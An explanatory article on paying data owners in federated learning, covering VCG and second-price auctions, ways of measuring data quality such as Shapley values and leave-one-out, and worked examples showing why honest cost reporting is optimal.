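# Truthful payments for data in federated learning: VCG mechanisms and uniform prices for data quality

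## Why data owners must be paid, and what a truthful payment is

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without any of them handing the data over. Taking part takes money and effort, so an organiser who wants good data usually has to pay for it without seeing it. Economists and computer scientists have proposed payment rules under which each participant does best by honestly reporting the cost and quality of its data. The best-known rules belong to the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) family, named after three economists who published the founding papers between 1961 and 1973.

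A data owner is a company, hospital or device that holds private data and may join the federation for pay. The server, or organiser, collects reports from the owners, decides how much data to accept, runs the training and makes the payments.

*Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* (Tu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) divides the training into three steps. The server sends a starting model to the owners it has selected. Each owner trains that model on its own data and uploads the result. The server then combines the uploads, often by averaging their parameters, and sends the new model back for another round. The rounds continue until the model reaches a target accuracy. The raw records stay with their owners, but the uploads can still leak information. In one attack the survey describes, an adversary joins as an ordinary participant and uses a generative model to learn what the other participants'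 data look like.

### Why an owner may stay out or free-ride

An owner who joins uses computing power and bandwidth, has to collect and clean the data, and accepts some remaining privacy risk. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025) observe in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* that the benefits, however, often come late, are uncertain, and go to everyone in the federation. A hospital with excellent records may contribute the most and receive the same model as a hospital whose records were of little use.

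A business that contributes data may also help a competitor. In *Optimal Procurement Auction for Cooperative Production of Virtual Products*, Cong, Weng and colleagues (2020) consider banks that train a shared model to predict credit risk. They value the model to each bank as the fall in its bad-debt rate times the amount it has lent. By this measure, a bank with €1 billion in loans gains €2 million if its bad-debt rate falls by 0.2 percentage points. A rival of the same size that uses the model equally well gains the same amount, even if nearly all the useful records came from the first bank.

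Another user can also use the trained model at no extra cost, which encourages owners to free-ride, hoping to get the model while others supply the data. Free-riding takes little skill. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya list several tricks, the crudest of which is to send back the model the server has just sent. A more careful free-rider adds a little noise to it first, or subtracts one round's model from the next and submits the difference as if it came from training. Training usually still converges, but the model is worse and the honest participants have done the free-riders' share of the work.

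Losing a data owner can do more damage than a free-rider does. On some platforms, such as FATE from the Chinese bank WeBank, the finished model consists of encrypted parts that belong to individual owners, so it can stop working if one of them leaves. In *A Multi-player Game for Studying Federated Learning Incentive Schemes*, Ng, Chen and colleagues (2020) therefore treat suitable incentives as necessary for keeping high-quality owners, especially businesses, over the long term.

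### What the server does not know

Setting payments is hard because the server doesn't know what data each owner has or what it costs them to contribute it. *A VCG-based Fair Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Cong, Yu and colleagues, 2020) models this private information as two numbers per owner. Data quality measures how much useful data the owner holds, so it is higher for larger or better datasets. Cost type determines the owner's cost of contributing. In the simplest version, which the paper uses in its simulations, cost equals cost type times the data quality accepted, so an owner with cost type 2 who contributes 10 units bears a cost of 20. The owner's gain is the payment minus that cost.

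At least at first, the server has only the owners' unchecked statements, or self-reports, for both numbers. If the server reimburses whatever cost an owner states, the owner with a cost of 20 can state 30 and keep the difference. If the server posts a fixed price, nobody gains by lying about costs, but the server has to guess the price. A price that is too low keeps useful owners away, while one that is too high uses up the budget or buys data that are not worth their cost.

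The economist William Vickrey addressed the same difficulty in a different setting in his 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. He imagined a public agency that buys all of a commodity from its sellers and resells it. The agency could set the efficient price if it knew the true costs, but it would have to get most of that knowledge from sellers and buyers, who could move the price in their own favour by misreporting. Vickrey proposed payment terms that make a truthful report the most profitable one. The idea is easiest to see in an auction for a single object.

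### The second-price auction, and its reverse

Three people make sealed bids for a painting that is worth 100 to Ana, 80 to Ben and 50 to Carla. If the winner pays her own bid, Ana will want to bid less than 100, and how much less depends on what she expects the others to bid. Vickrey solved the case in which every bidder's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and a known maximum. With three bidders, each should bid two thirds of their true value, so Ana would bid about 67 and Ben about 53. But this works only if everyone reasons correctly and holds the same beliefs. If Ana underestimates the competition and bids 60 while a nervous Ben bids 70, the painting goes to Ben, who values it less.

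In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their true values, Ana wins, pays 80 and gains 20. Any other bid above 80 gives her the same result, because Ben's bid sets the price. If she bids below 80, she loses the painting and the gain of 20. Ben could win only by bidding more than 100, and he would then pay 100 for a painting worth 80 to him.

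The argument does not depend on these numbers. Whatever the highest rival bid is, a bidder wants to win if the painting is worth more than that and lose if it is worth less, and an honest bid produces the right outcome in both cases. Bidders therefore gain nothing by studying one another, and Vickrey counted this saving of effort among the method's chief advantages. Charging the third-highest bid, which he also considered, would sometimes make it profitable to bid above one's true value. Under that rule, Ben could bid 110, win, and pay only Carla's 50.

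In the simple case that Vickrey solved, the seller receives the same average price whether the winner pays the highest or the second-highest bid, because people bid higher when their own bid does not set the price. With three bidders, that average is half the maximum value. The second-price rule is vulnerable to collusion, though, since Ana pays only 50 if she persuades Ben to bid 50.

In a reverse auction, several sellers state their costs to one buyer. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe it as the most common form of auction in federated learning, since the server is normally the one seeking data owners. Suppose a server needs one more set of medical scans and three clinics hold equally good sets. Contributing would cost North Clinic 30, East Clinic 50 and West Clinic 70. The clinic that states the lowest cost wins and receives the second-lowest stated cost. If all three report honestly,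 North wins and receives 50, a gain of 20. North would still receive 50 if it stated 45, but would lose the contract if it stated 55. East could win by stating 25, but it would receive only 30 for scans that cost it 50 to supply.

The server pays 20 more than North's cost because it would not otherwise learn that cost. North reports its cost truthfully only because the server has committed to a price that North's report cannot change. If the server promised to pay North's stated cost instead, North would state something just under 50.

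In a federation, though, the server usually wants data from many owners at once and in different amounts. The VCG payment applies the same principle, paying each owner the amount its presence adds to revenue net of the other owners' costs. Vickrey had already worked out a version for sellers who can supply any quantity, which pays a seller for each unit at the market price that would have resulted had the seller stopped at that unit. He objected that the agency running the market would pay out more than it took in, and that larger suppliers would earn a higher average price than smaller ones for the same good. Both complaints also apply to data.

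### Four properties of a good payment rule

Work on incentives in federated learning judges payment rules by a small set of standard properties. The revenue function gives what the trained model earns for any amount of data quality accepted, and social surplus is that revenue minus the costs of all owners. With these terms, the four properties take a sentence each:

- A rule is dominant-strategy truthful if honest reporting is best for each owner whatever the others report.
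- It has individual rationality if no honest owner loses by taking part.
- It has weak budget balance if the total of all payments never exceeds the revenue.
- It maximises surplus if the server accepts exactly the data that make social surplus as large as possible.

In the clinic example, suppose the extra scans bring in 100. The surplus is 70 if the server takes North's scans, 50 if it takes East's and 30 if it takes West's, so choosing the clinic with the lowest cost maximises surplus. North gains 20, while East and West spend and receive nothing, so nobody loses. The payment of 50 is well below the revenue.

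If the scans bring in only 40, the server loses money under the plain second-price rule. Buying from North is still worthwhile, since North's cost is 30, but under the rule the server must pay 50 and so loses 10. The server can avoid this loss by announcing that it will never pay more than the scans bring in. North then receives 40 and still has no reason to lie, because its report affects neither the cap nor East's stated cost. The VCG payment already includes this cap. Without North the server would buy nothing, so North's presence adds 40 and North receives 40. Keeping total payments within revenue is harder when the server pays many owners at once, and it depends on the shape of the revenue function.

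Truthfulness and budget balance each have variants. Under the weaker Bayesian form of truthfulness, honesty is an owner's best choice only when the others are honest too. Strong budget balance requires the server to pay out exactly what it takes in, while the weak form lets it keep a profit. Tu and colleagues measure budget balance against a budget set in advance, whereas Cong, Yu and colleagues measure it against the trained model's revenue, which is harder to satisfy when the model earns little.

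Individual rationality is also weaker than its name suggests. It means only that an owner's payment at least covers the owner's cost, assuming that staying out is worth zero. It doesn't protect a bank that fears strengthening a rival unless the bank includes that harm in the cost it reports.

Cong, Yu and colleagues add fairness as a fifth aim. They let the federation's designer define it, and one common choice is to pay every owner the same amount per unit of data quality.

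### Where the subject came from

Vickrey's paper dealt with auctions and sellers of ordinary goods. Edward Clarke, writing on the pricing of public goods in 1971, and Theodore Groves, writing on incentives in teams in 1973, extended the principle to a much broader range of group decisions. Over the same years, Leonid Hurwicz was building the general theory of mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that self-interested people produce a good collective result. Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen later brought VCG mechanisms into computer science. Varian and Harris (2014) report in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* that Facebook used a VCG auction to sell its advertisements.

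Incentive design for federated learning became a separate research topic in 2019, when Mingshu Cong and co-workers defined it as the search for the best organisation and payment structure for a federation. In July 2020 the group published Procurement-VCG, a payment rule for producers whose costs and capacity limits are both private, in the procurement paper with the example of the banks. Fair-VCG followed in August 2020, in the paper that defines data quality and cost type. It applied the approach directly to federated learning and added an adjustment to each VCG payment to make the payments fairer. In 2024 Cong and colleagues heavily revised that paper and returned to the name Procurement-VCG. The revision treats federated learning and crowdsourcing as examples of many suppliers jointly producing a digital good.

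According to the 2024 revision, the objectives of the IEEE 3652.1 guide to federated machine learning include the same goals: incentive compatibility (another term for truthfulness), surplus maximisation, individual rationality and budget balance. The revision cites a white paper released in June 2021 by IEEE, the engineering association that issues the standard. IEEE (2021) describes the guide more broadly, as a framework covering definitions, application scenarios, performance evaluation and regulation, and its keywords for the guide include "incentive mechanism" and "economic viability".

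## Choosing a measurable unit of data quality

A price per unit of data quality needs a unit that means the same thing for every owner. To tell whether the owner of a thousand sharp scans and the owner of ten thousand blurred ones received the same price per unit, we must measure both datasets on the same scale.

In Fair-VCG, Cong and colleagues represent each owner's data quality, which covers both amount and usefulness, with a single number, q. The server accepts a share of each owner's data, from none to all, and multiplies q by that share, so half of a dataset counts as half its quality. In the general model, revenue can depend on each owner's accepted quality separately, but in the simulations it is a constant times the square root of the total accepted quality. The square root builds in diminishing returns, and using the total makes units of quality interchangeable across owners.

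The paper suggests measuring q by how much a dataset improves the trained model, and leaves the measurement to a separate module on the server. But that improvement depends on which other datasets the model is trained on.

### When qualities do not add up

Suppose the three clinics from the auction example offer scans, and the server counts every hundred scans as one unit of quality. North and East have 16 units each, and West has 9. The server expects revenue of 10 times the square root of the total number of units. But North and East hold copies of the same adult scans, while all of West's scans show children. Revenue actually comes separately from adult and child patients, and each part is 10 times the square root of the number of distinct units for that group.

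| Clinics in the federation | Revenue by the server's formula | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| North alone | 40 | 40 |
| West alone | 30 | 30 |
| North and East | 57 | 40 |
| North and West | 50 | 70 |
| All three | 64 | 70 |

For all three clinics together, the formula is only 6 below the actual revenue, so checking the total might not reveal a problem. But the formula gives East's addition to what the other two clinics earn as 14 when it is actually zero, and West's as 7 when it is actually 30. Every clinic reported its scans honestly, and the error comes entirely from the unit.

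*Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning* (Shi, Yu and Leung, 2021) sorts methods for evaluating contributions into five classes: self-reported information, individual evaluation, utility games, Shapley values and empirical methods. *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models* (2025) gives a similar list and adds the least core, which divides value with priority on fairness to groups of owners. The classes differ in what the server must know, how much computation they need, and whether the contribution score is available before training.

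### Counting samples and labels

The sample count is the easiest unit to collect. Each owner reports one number before training starts, and the server can add the numbers up. But the count is self-reported, and Shi and colleagues object that methods using self-reported information rely on owners being honest and able to assess their own data. In federated averaging, the standard way of combining uploads, the server already weights each upload by the owner's sample count. Zhang, Wu and Pan (2022), in *Auction-Based Ex-Post-Payment Incentive Mechanism Design for Horizontal Federated Learning*, warn that owners are likely to lie about the count, which makes the model worse.

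Even an honest count of examples can misrepresent how useful a dataset is, because wrong labels and an uneven mix of classes also matter. Deng, Lyu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving Federated Learning With Quality-Aware User Incentive and Auto-Weighted Model Aggregation* that no established formula turns such factors into a measure of quality, and that the server usually cannot observe them.

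Counting samples by label captures some of the differences in kind. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, built an auction called LCSFLA on this idea, with connected vehicles as the data owners. The server computes an owner's quality in four steps:

1. For each class of data, such as a type of traffic sign, it keeps a running total of the samples the model has trained on.
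2. It subtracts each total from the largest one. The difference, which the paper calls the data category discrepancy, shows how far a class lags behind.
3. It sets a target number of samples for each class, with higher targets for scarcer classes. The unit data quality is the value of one sample, which is greatest when an owner holds exactly the target number. Owners with many classes get a small bonus.
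4. It multiplies the owner's samples in each class by their unit data quality and adds up the classes. It then multiplies the result by the number of training passes and by 0.95 for every round in which the owner has already taken part.

The value of one sample is α[1 − (1 − b)(νd/ι − 1)²], where d is the number of samples the owner has in the class, ι is the target, b is the bonus for variety, and α is the maximum value, which was 2 in the experiments. The factor ν flattens the curve near the target, and in its simplest form equals e^(1 − d/ι). If the target is 100 and a newcomer holds only one class out of ten, each sample is worth about 1.94 when the newcomer has 50 samples, 2 with 100, and about 1.32 with 300. Total quality for one training pass is then about 97, 200 and 395, so tripling the data from 100 to 300 samples only about doubles the quality.

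The server needs label counts from every owner. Owners report these counts themselves, and the counts reveal something about their private data. Tan and colleagues argue that owners gain little by manipulating the counts because they cannot predict the current gaps, and they add a deposit to the auction. Even with accurate counts, the measure cannot detect wrong labels or copied data. The server computes each owner's quality from the gaps left by earlier rounds, so two owners chosen in the same round can both receive full credit for filling the same gap.

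In simulations, the server chose 10 of 100 owners per round, and classes were unevenly spread among the owners. With LCSFLA, the final model recognised handwritten digits with 97.2% accuracy, against 92.4% when the server chose owners at random. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, accuracy was 56.7% with LCSFLA and 54.5% with random choice. Without the 0.95 discount, the photograph model reached 45% accuracy after 10 rounds, compared with 30 under random choice, but it finished at 51.1%, worse than random choice. According to the researchers, this happened because owners with little data had almost no chance of selection, so the model never learned from them. None of the experiments included an owner who misreported its labels.

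### Testing each owner's model

Under individual evaluation, the server tests the model each owner uploads. It needs a validation set, meaning labelled examples of its own that resemble the cases the finished model will face. If the server in the clinic example tested only on adult scans, West's data would look worthless.

Zhang and colleagues consider plain accuracy unfair because some examples are easy for everyone. They give more weight to examples where the owners' models assign less probability to the correct answer. An owner's score is the weighted average of the probabilities its own model assigns to the correct answers. Suppose all three clinics' models give the right answer 90% probability on one scan. On a second scan, North's and East's models give it 10% and West's gives it 80%. North would score 0.50 and West 0.85 with equal weights, but about 0.15 and 0.81 with the difficulty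 weights. However, a mislabelled validation scan would also look hard and could dominate the result.

Some servers skip the validation set and score each owner's update by its cosine similarity to the combined update, which measures how closely their directions match. This rewards owners for resembling the majority. Shi and colleagues note that when owners hold different kinds of data, an unusual update may contain knowledge that the others lack. Individual scores also ignore overlap, so North and East each get full credit for the same scans.

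All such tests come after training, whereas Fair-VCG needs q before the server decides what to accept. Deng and colleagues therefore estimate quality from past rounds. Their system learns how much weight each upload should have in the combined model and treats that weight as a sign of quality. It then uses each owner's record to estimate that owner's quality in the next round, though a new owner has no record.

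### Removing one owner at a time

Shi and colleagues' utility games are rules for sharing what a group produces. The most common in federated learning is the marginal loss rule, or leave-one-out. An owner's score under this rule is the value of the full model minus the value of a model made without that owner. A server with access to the individual uploads can calculate this score with little computation by removing one upload at a time from the combined model and testing what remains.

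Leave-one-out gives the clinics scores of 0 for North, 0 for East and 30 for West. These add up to 30 although the model earns 70, and a price per unit of quality measured this way would pay nothing for the adult scans. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) describes this weakness more generally, noting that leave-one-out overlooks interactions between datasets.

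### Averaging over all orders

An owner's Shapley value, introduced by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, is the average amount the owner adds across all the orders in which the owners could join. Three clinics can join in six orders. North adds 40 in the three orders where it comes before East and nothing in the other three, so its Shapley value is 20. East also gets 20 and West gets 30, and the three values sum to the full 70. An owner who never adds anything has a value of zero, and two owners who always add the same amount have the same value.

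The calculation is expensive. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) describes the exact version as prohibitive, because the server must repeat the entire federated run for every group of owners. Ten owners form 1,023 groups and twenty form more than a million. Researchers have found several shortcuts:

- In the multi-round method, the server trains one model and keeps the uploads. In each round it combines them for every possible group, tests the results, computes Shapley values and adds these up over the rounds. This avoids retraining, but the number of tests still doubles with each additional owner.
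- The server can sample some of the joining orders. According to *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026), such methods cut the number of tests for n owners to the order of n log² n, which means hundreds for twenty owners. *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025) cautions that simple random sampling gives noisy estimates and needs many samples to settle.
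- A method called GTG-Shapley also skips rounds in which the model barely improves, and stops working through an order once the remaining gain is small.

Even an exact Shapley value for a dataset depends on who else is in the federation. North's is 20 with East and 40 without. The value also depends on how owners enroll their data. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, cites earlier work showing that Shapley-based rewards can encourage owners to split their data strategically. An owner can also gain by copying its data. If North enrolled a second time with the same scans, three members would split the 40 for those scans, and North would get two of the three shares, about 27 instead of 20.

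### How closely the cheap scores follow the Shapley value

In *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately the shortcuts estimate Shapley values. They split each of four image collections unevenly among nine simulated owners and ran every experiment ten times. To get the true values, they trained a separate model for every possible group of owners.

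They also tested a new score, Fair-Private, which needs only a few model tests per owner. It averages an owner's leave-one-out score with the value that the owner's upload alone adds to the starting model, then rescales the scores to sum to the value of the full model. For the clinics this gives 20, 20 and 30, the same as the Shapley value, but the two can differ when there are more owners. The table shows the average Spearman correlation with the true Shapley value, which is 1 when two scores rank the owners identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

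| Images | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Multi-round Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Brain scans | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Tissue slides | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.48 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Cosine similarity did far worse, with a correlation to the multi-round Shapley value below 0.1 on three of the collections and 0.21 on the fourth. Leave-one-out got worse as the federation grew. On the photographs, its correlation with the multi-round value fell from 0.79 with six owners to 0.43 with fifteen, while Fair-Private's fell only from 0.95 to 0.87.

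Payments, however, depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues compare scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97 with scores of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35. Both sets rank the owners the same way, but if the owners divide $10,000 in proportion to their scores, the top one receives $9,700 in the first case and $3,500 in the second. On the skin-lesion images, Fair-Private ranked the owners quite well, but its scores were about 19 times as far from the true scores as those of the multi-round method. A server could reasonably use it to choose owners or spot bad data, but should be more careful about using it to set prices.

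The easily computed scores did help the model. In another experiment, the researchers gave owners increasingly unreliable labels and used the scores to weight their uploads. Fair-Private produced a better model than equal weighting, leave-one-out or cosine similarity, and nearly matched the multi-round Shapley value.

Any of these scores also depends on what the server tests. Pejo scored 4 or 20 simulated owners on census records, photographs and film reviews, using GTG-Shapley with four different tests. These were accuracy, equal treatment of different groups (left out for the reviews), stability under random noise, and resistance to inputs altered to fool the model. With 20 owners, the correlation between the accuracy score and any other score stayed between −0.08 and 0.08. With four owners it ranged from −0.39 to 0.31, but chance can easily change a ranking of four. Accuracy is therefore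 a poor basis for pricing data if customers will pay for a model that is hard to fool. The appropriate test for a payment rule is the revenue the model brings in.

### Putting a price on weighted units

Shi and colleagues' fifth class, empirical methods, includes FedCCEA, which trains a small neural network to predict the federation's accuracy from the amount of data each owner uses. It then uses the network's first-layer weights to measure each owner's importance. So far it works only for simple tasks.

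Procurement-VCG, the 2024 revision by Cong and colleagues, has a similar structure but works directly with revenue. It replaces q with the plain quantity x that the server buys from each owner, and assumes that revenue equals φ(w·x). Here w·x is the sum of the owners' quantities, each multiplied by that owner's weight, and φ converts this sum into money. The server therefore has to estimate one weight per owner and the curve φ, instead of a separate revenue figure for every combination of quantities.

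To find the weights, the server observes how much revenue would rise if it bought slightly more data from each owner, and repeats this at several stages as the quantities change. Suppose another hundred scans would at first add 2 if they came from North and 6 if they came from West. Later, with more data in the federation, they would add 1 and 3. West's scans are worth three times as much at both stages, so the weights are 1 and 3, and the common factors 2 and 1 give the slope of φ at each stage. Real observations are noisy, so the server uses non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard technique that finds the non-negative weights and slopes whose products come closest to the observed increases. It then draws a smooth curve through the slopes and calculates the area under it to recover revenue.

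The price now applies to weighted units, so at a price of 2 per weighted unit, North receives 2 per hundred scans and West receives 6. Only the ratios between weights matter, since doubling every weight and halving the price leaves all payments unchanged. Owners who receive the same price per weighted unit can receive very different prices per scan, so a federation that promises equal unit prices should publish its weights.

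Cong and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated suppliers with 10% noise in the observations. After 50 stages, the purchased quantities had settled close to the exact solution. Revenue in this simulation was a constant times the square root of the plain sum, so every supplier's true weight was the same. The experiment therefore tested the method's tolerance of noise but not its ability to find unequal weights.

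Weights can account for West's more valuable scans, but not for the overlap between North and East. If the server makes its observations while both clinics are contributing everything, a few scans more or fewer from either make no difference, because the other already holds them. Both clinics then get a weight of zero, although their scans earn 40 of the 70. The researchers prove that a simplified revenue curve keeps owners truthful if it leads the server to buy the same quantities as the real curve would and meets certain other conditions. Here the simplified curve fails the first condition, because it would lead the server to stop buying adult scans. If the server knows about the overlap, it could treat North and East as one supplier, but it would then need another rule to divide the payment between them.

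## Computing VCG payments from reported costs and quantities

Once the server has a unit for measuring data quality, it can work out how much to buy from each owner and what to pay. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya list the VCG mechanism among the most common auctions in federated learning. To find what an owner adds, the server compares the best purchase it can make when that owner is included with the best it can make when that owner is excluded.

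### From reports to payments

Fair-VCG and Procurement-VCG follow nearly the same steps:

1. Each owner submits a sealed report of two numbers, the most data quality it offers and its cost type.
2. The server chooses the amounts x to accept, never more than an owner offers, so that revenue minus all stated costs is as large as possible.
3. For each owner i, the server solves the problem again as if i had never joined. The amounts it would then accept from the others are z.
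4. The owners contribute the accepted amounts, and the server trains the model.
5. The server pays owner i

pᵢ = [r(x) − r(z)] − Σ [cₖ(xₖ) − cₖ(zₖ)]

Here r is the revenue function, cₖ is owner k's reported cost, and the sum covers every owner except i. The difference r(x) − r(z) is the revenue that i's presence adds. The sum is the change in the other owners' costs, and it is often negative because the server would buy more from them without i. Owner i is then also paid for the costs it saves the others.

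Owner i's stated cost does not appear in the formula. It matters only because it influences how much the server accepts. An equivalent version makes the proofs easier. Let S be the largest surplus the server can reach with everyone, and S₋ᵢ the largest it can reach without i. Then

pᵢ = cᵢ(xᵢ) + S − S₋ᵢ

so each owner receives its stated cost plus the amount by which it raises the best possible surplus.

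The server has to know the revenue function and the general form of the cost functions beforehand. In Fair-VCG, Cong and colleagues propose estimating revenue from the trained model's economic performance and cost functions from market surveys, so that each owner only has to report the number that distinguishes it from the others.

Procurement-VCG derives revenue from the model's customers. A separate pricing scheme, which builds on work by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean, charges customers the full value they place on the model, and the sum of these values replaces r(x). That scheme requires customers' valuations to be correlated. A bank may be both a customer and a data owner, and Cong and colleagues assume that its behaviour in the two roles is independent. Procurement-VCG also lets an owner offer several kinds of input, with a separate acceptance decision for each, so a clinic could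 offer adult and child scans as two quantities. It imposes a heavy penalty on any owner that fails to deliver what the server has accepted.

### Choosing how much to accept

Step 2 can be a hard optimisation problem, but it has a simple solution in the Fair-VCG simulations, which use square-root revenue and fixed unit costs. If revenue is α√Q, where Q is total accepted quality and α is a constant, one more unit of quality adds about α/(2√Q), the marginal revenue.

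The server sorts the owners by stated unit cost, cheapest first, and goes down the list. For each owner it does one of three things:

- If marginal revenue would still be at least the owner's unit cost after adding the whole offer, it accepts everything.
- If marginal revenue is already at or below the owner's unit cost, it accepts nothing.
- Otherwise it accepts just enough to bring the total to (α/2c)², where c is the owner's unit cost. At that total, marginal revenue equals c.

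The rule finds the best purchase because the cheapest way to obtain any total is to buy from the cheapest owners first, and each further unit is worth buying until its cost exceeds the value it adds. The server always buys from the cheapest owner because the square-root curve is infinitely steep at zero.

When two owners state the same cost, Fair-VCG accepts them in the order they come. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (Karaca, Sessa and colleagues, 2017) studies VCG payments for divisible goods such as electricity and breaks ties by an order of bidders fixed in advance. The order can change how much a tied owner sells, but not an honest owner's profit, which is S − S₋ᵢ, because all tied solutions reach the same S.

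### A federation of three owners

Owners A, B and C offer data of the same kind, so their units can be added together. A model trained on Q units in total earns 18√Q, so marginal revenue is 9/√Q.

| Owner | Data quality held | Cost per unit | Cost of contributing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 0.50 | 8.50 |
| B | 32 | 0.98 | 31.36 |
| C | 32 | 0.50 | 16.00 |

Suppose all three report honestly. The server considers A first, then C, then B. A's data bring the total to 17, where marginal revenue is 2.18. C's data raise the total to 49 and lower marginal revenue to 1.29. B's data raise the total to 81 and lower marginal revenue to 1. This is above B's cost of 0.98 per unit, so the server accepts all the data. Revenue is 18 × 9 = 162, costs are 55.86 and the surplus is 106.14.

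The server then leaves out each owner in turn. In all three cases it would still accept everything from the remaining two.

| Owner left out | Units that remain | Revenue without the owner | Payment to the owner | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 144 | 18 | 9.50 |
| B | 49 | 126 | 36 | 4.64 |
| C | 49 | 126 | 36 | 20.00 |

The other owners' costs do not change when one owner leaves, because they already contribute all they have. Each payment therefore equals the revenue that would be lost without that owner. B and C both receive 36, although C's costs are about half of B's. The payments total 90, which leaves the server 72.

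The other owners' costs affect an owner's VCG payment once the server no longer buys all the offered data. One of the Fair-VCG simulations has ten owners with one unit each and unit costs of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. Revenue is about 3.16√Q. The server accepts the six cheapest owners, and each has a VCG payment of 0.67, whether its cost is 0.1 or 0.6. If any one of them were missing, the server would keep the other five and buy about a tenth of a unit from the owner with cost 0.7. Revenue would fall by 0.60 and the replacement data would cost 0.07, which add up to the missing owner's payment of 0.67.

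### What B earns by misstating its cost

A and C contribute all of their 49 units whether or not B joins, so if the server accepts x units from B, it pays B 18√(49 + x) − 126. The table shows the results when B's true unit cost is 0.98 but B reports a different cost, while A and C report honestly.

| Unit cost B states | Units accepted | Payment | B's true cost | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
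| 0.50 | 32 | 36.00 | 31.36 | 4.64 |
| 0.98 (honest) | 32 | 36.00 | 31.36 | 4.64 |
| 1.05 | 24.47 | 28.29 | 23.98 | 4.31 |
| 1.10 | 17.94 | 21.27 | 17.58 | 3.69 |
| 1.20 | 7.25 | 9.00 | 7.10 | 1.90 |
| 1.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When B reports a cost of 1.20, the server stops buying at a total of (9/1.2)² = 56.25 units, so it buys only 7.25 from B. B receives more per unit than before, about 1.24 instead of 1.125, but sells so few units that its profit falls by more than half. Reporting any cost up to 1.00 gives the same result as reporting the true cost.

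B's exaggeration also raises the payments to A and C. B now has unsold data that the server could buy, at B's stated cost of 1.20 per unit, to replace A's or C's. Without A, the server would buy 17 more units from B, so A's payment rises from 18 to 17 × 1.2 = 20.40. C's payment rises from 36 to 38.70. Together A and C gain 5.10, while B loses about 2.75, so the three could secretly agree that B will overstate its cost and the others will compensate it.

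Dominant-strategy truthfulness does not rule out such an agreement because it only concerns an owner who acts alone. Karaca and colleagues prove, under conditions on the costs and the market's constraints, that bidders who would all sell nothing if they bid honestly cannot gain by changing their bids together. This result does not cover A, B and C, who all sell data when they bid honestly.

### Why an owner does best by reporting honestly

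The table covers a few reports by one owner, while the general proof covers every owner, every cost and every combination of reports from the others.

Fix what the other owners report, and suppose owner i's report leads the server to accept the amounts x. Subtract i's true cost from its payment, and its profit is

[r(x) − Σ cₖ(xₖ) − cᵢ(xᵢ)] − S₋ᵢ

where cᵢ is now i's true cost and the sum again covers the others' stated costs. The argument then runs as follows:

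1. The server calculates S₋ᵢ as if i were absent, so nothing i reports can change it.
2. The part in square brackets is the federation's surplus, calculated with i's true cost. Call it W(x). Owner i earns the most when the server chooses the amounts that make W as large as possible.
3. If i reports honestly, the server maximises exactly W, over all amounts that the owners have offered.
4. Suppose i reports something else and the server chooses different amounts, x′. **Provided that x′ᵢ is no more than i really holds**, the server could also have chosen x′ after an honest report.
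5. After an honest report the server chose x because no other available amounts give a larger W. So W(x) is at least W(x′), and i gains nothing from the false report.

The proof covers a false cost report, a withheld quantity, or both. It also shows that the server's purchase maximises the true surplus as well as the reported surplus, because the reports are truthful.

Withholding data lowers B's profit under the VCG payment but would raise it under some other payment rules. If B offers only 15 of its 32 units, the total is 64 and revenue is 144. B receives 18, pays costs of 14.70 and earns 3.30 instead of 4.64. If the server instead paid every owner the same market price per unit, equal to marginal revenue, the price with all 32 units on offer would be 1.00 and B would earn 32 × 0.02 = 0.64. With only 15 on offer, the price would rise to 1.125 and B would earn about 2.18. Karaca and colleagues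 note the same weakness in electricity markets with marginal pricing, where a generator may hold back part of its supply. Under the VCG payment, B receives all the additional revenue that its data bring in, so it has no reason to keep the total small.

For the condition in bold in step 4, the proof requires that an owner not overstate its data quality. In Fair-VCG, Cong and colleagues assume that owners "cannot report a higher data quality than what they actually own". Procurement-VCG allows owners to overstate but relies on the penalty to deter them. If the server accepts more than an owner has, the owner cannot deliver and its profit becomes strongly negative.

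An inflated offer does no harm if the server accepts no more than the owner has. If B states a cost of 1.20, the server accepts 7.25 units whether B offers 32 or 60. If B instead states its true cost of 0.98 and offers 60, the server accepts about 35.3 units, 3.3 more than B has. The penalty deters B only if the server detects the shortfall. A server can count missing scans, but blurred scans reported as sharp are harder to detect.

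The proof does not depend on the square-root revenue or on fixed unit costs. Karaca and colleagues prove truthfulness for costs of almost any shape, including a power plant's start-up costs, which a server would have to treat as a lump sum. The proof does require the server to find the true maximum. If the server finds only an approximate solution, step 5 can fail, because an owner's false report might lead it to a better purchase.

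In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025) instead treat the cost per sample as public and the kind of data each owner holds as private. Each owner wants a model that is accurate enough on its own data and gets a benefit of 1 from reaching that target. The VCG payment gives each owner the total benefit of the others minus their costs, plus a term that does not depend on the owner's own report. In a federation of four where everyone reaches the target and the other three have total costs of 0.6, the payment is 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 plus the independent term. The paper uses a simpler payment because the exact optimum is too hard to compute in its setting.

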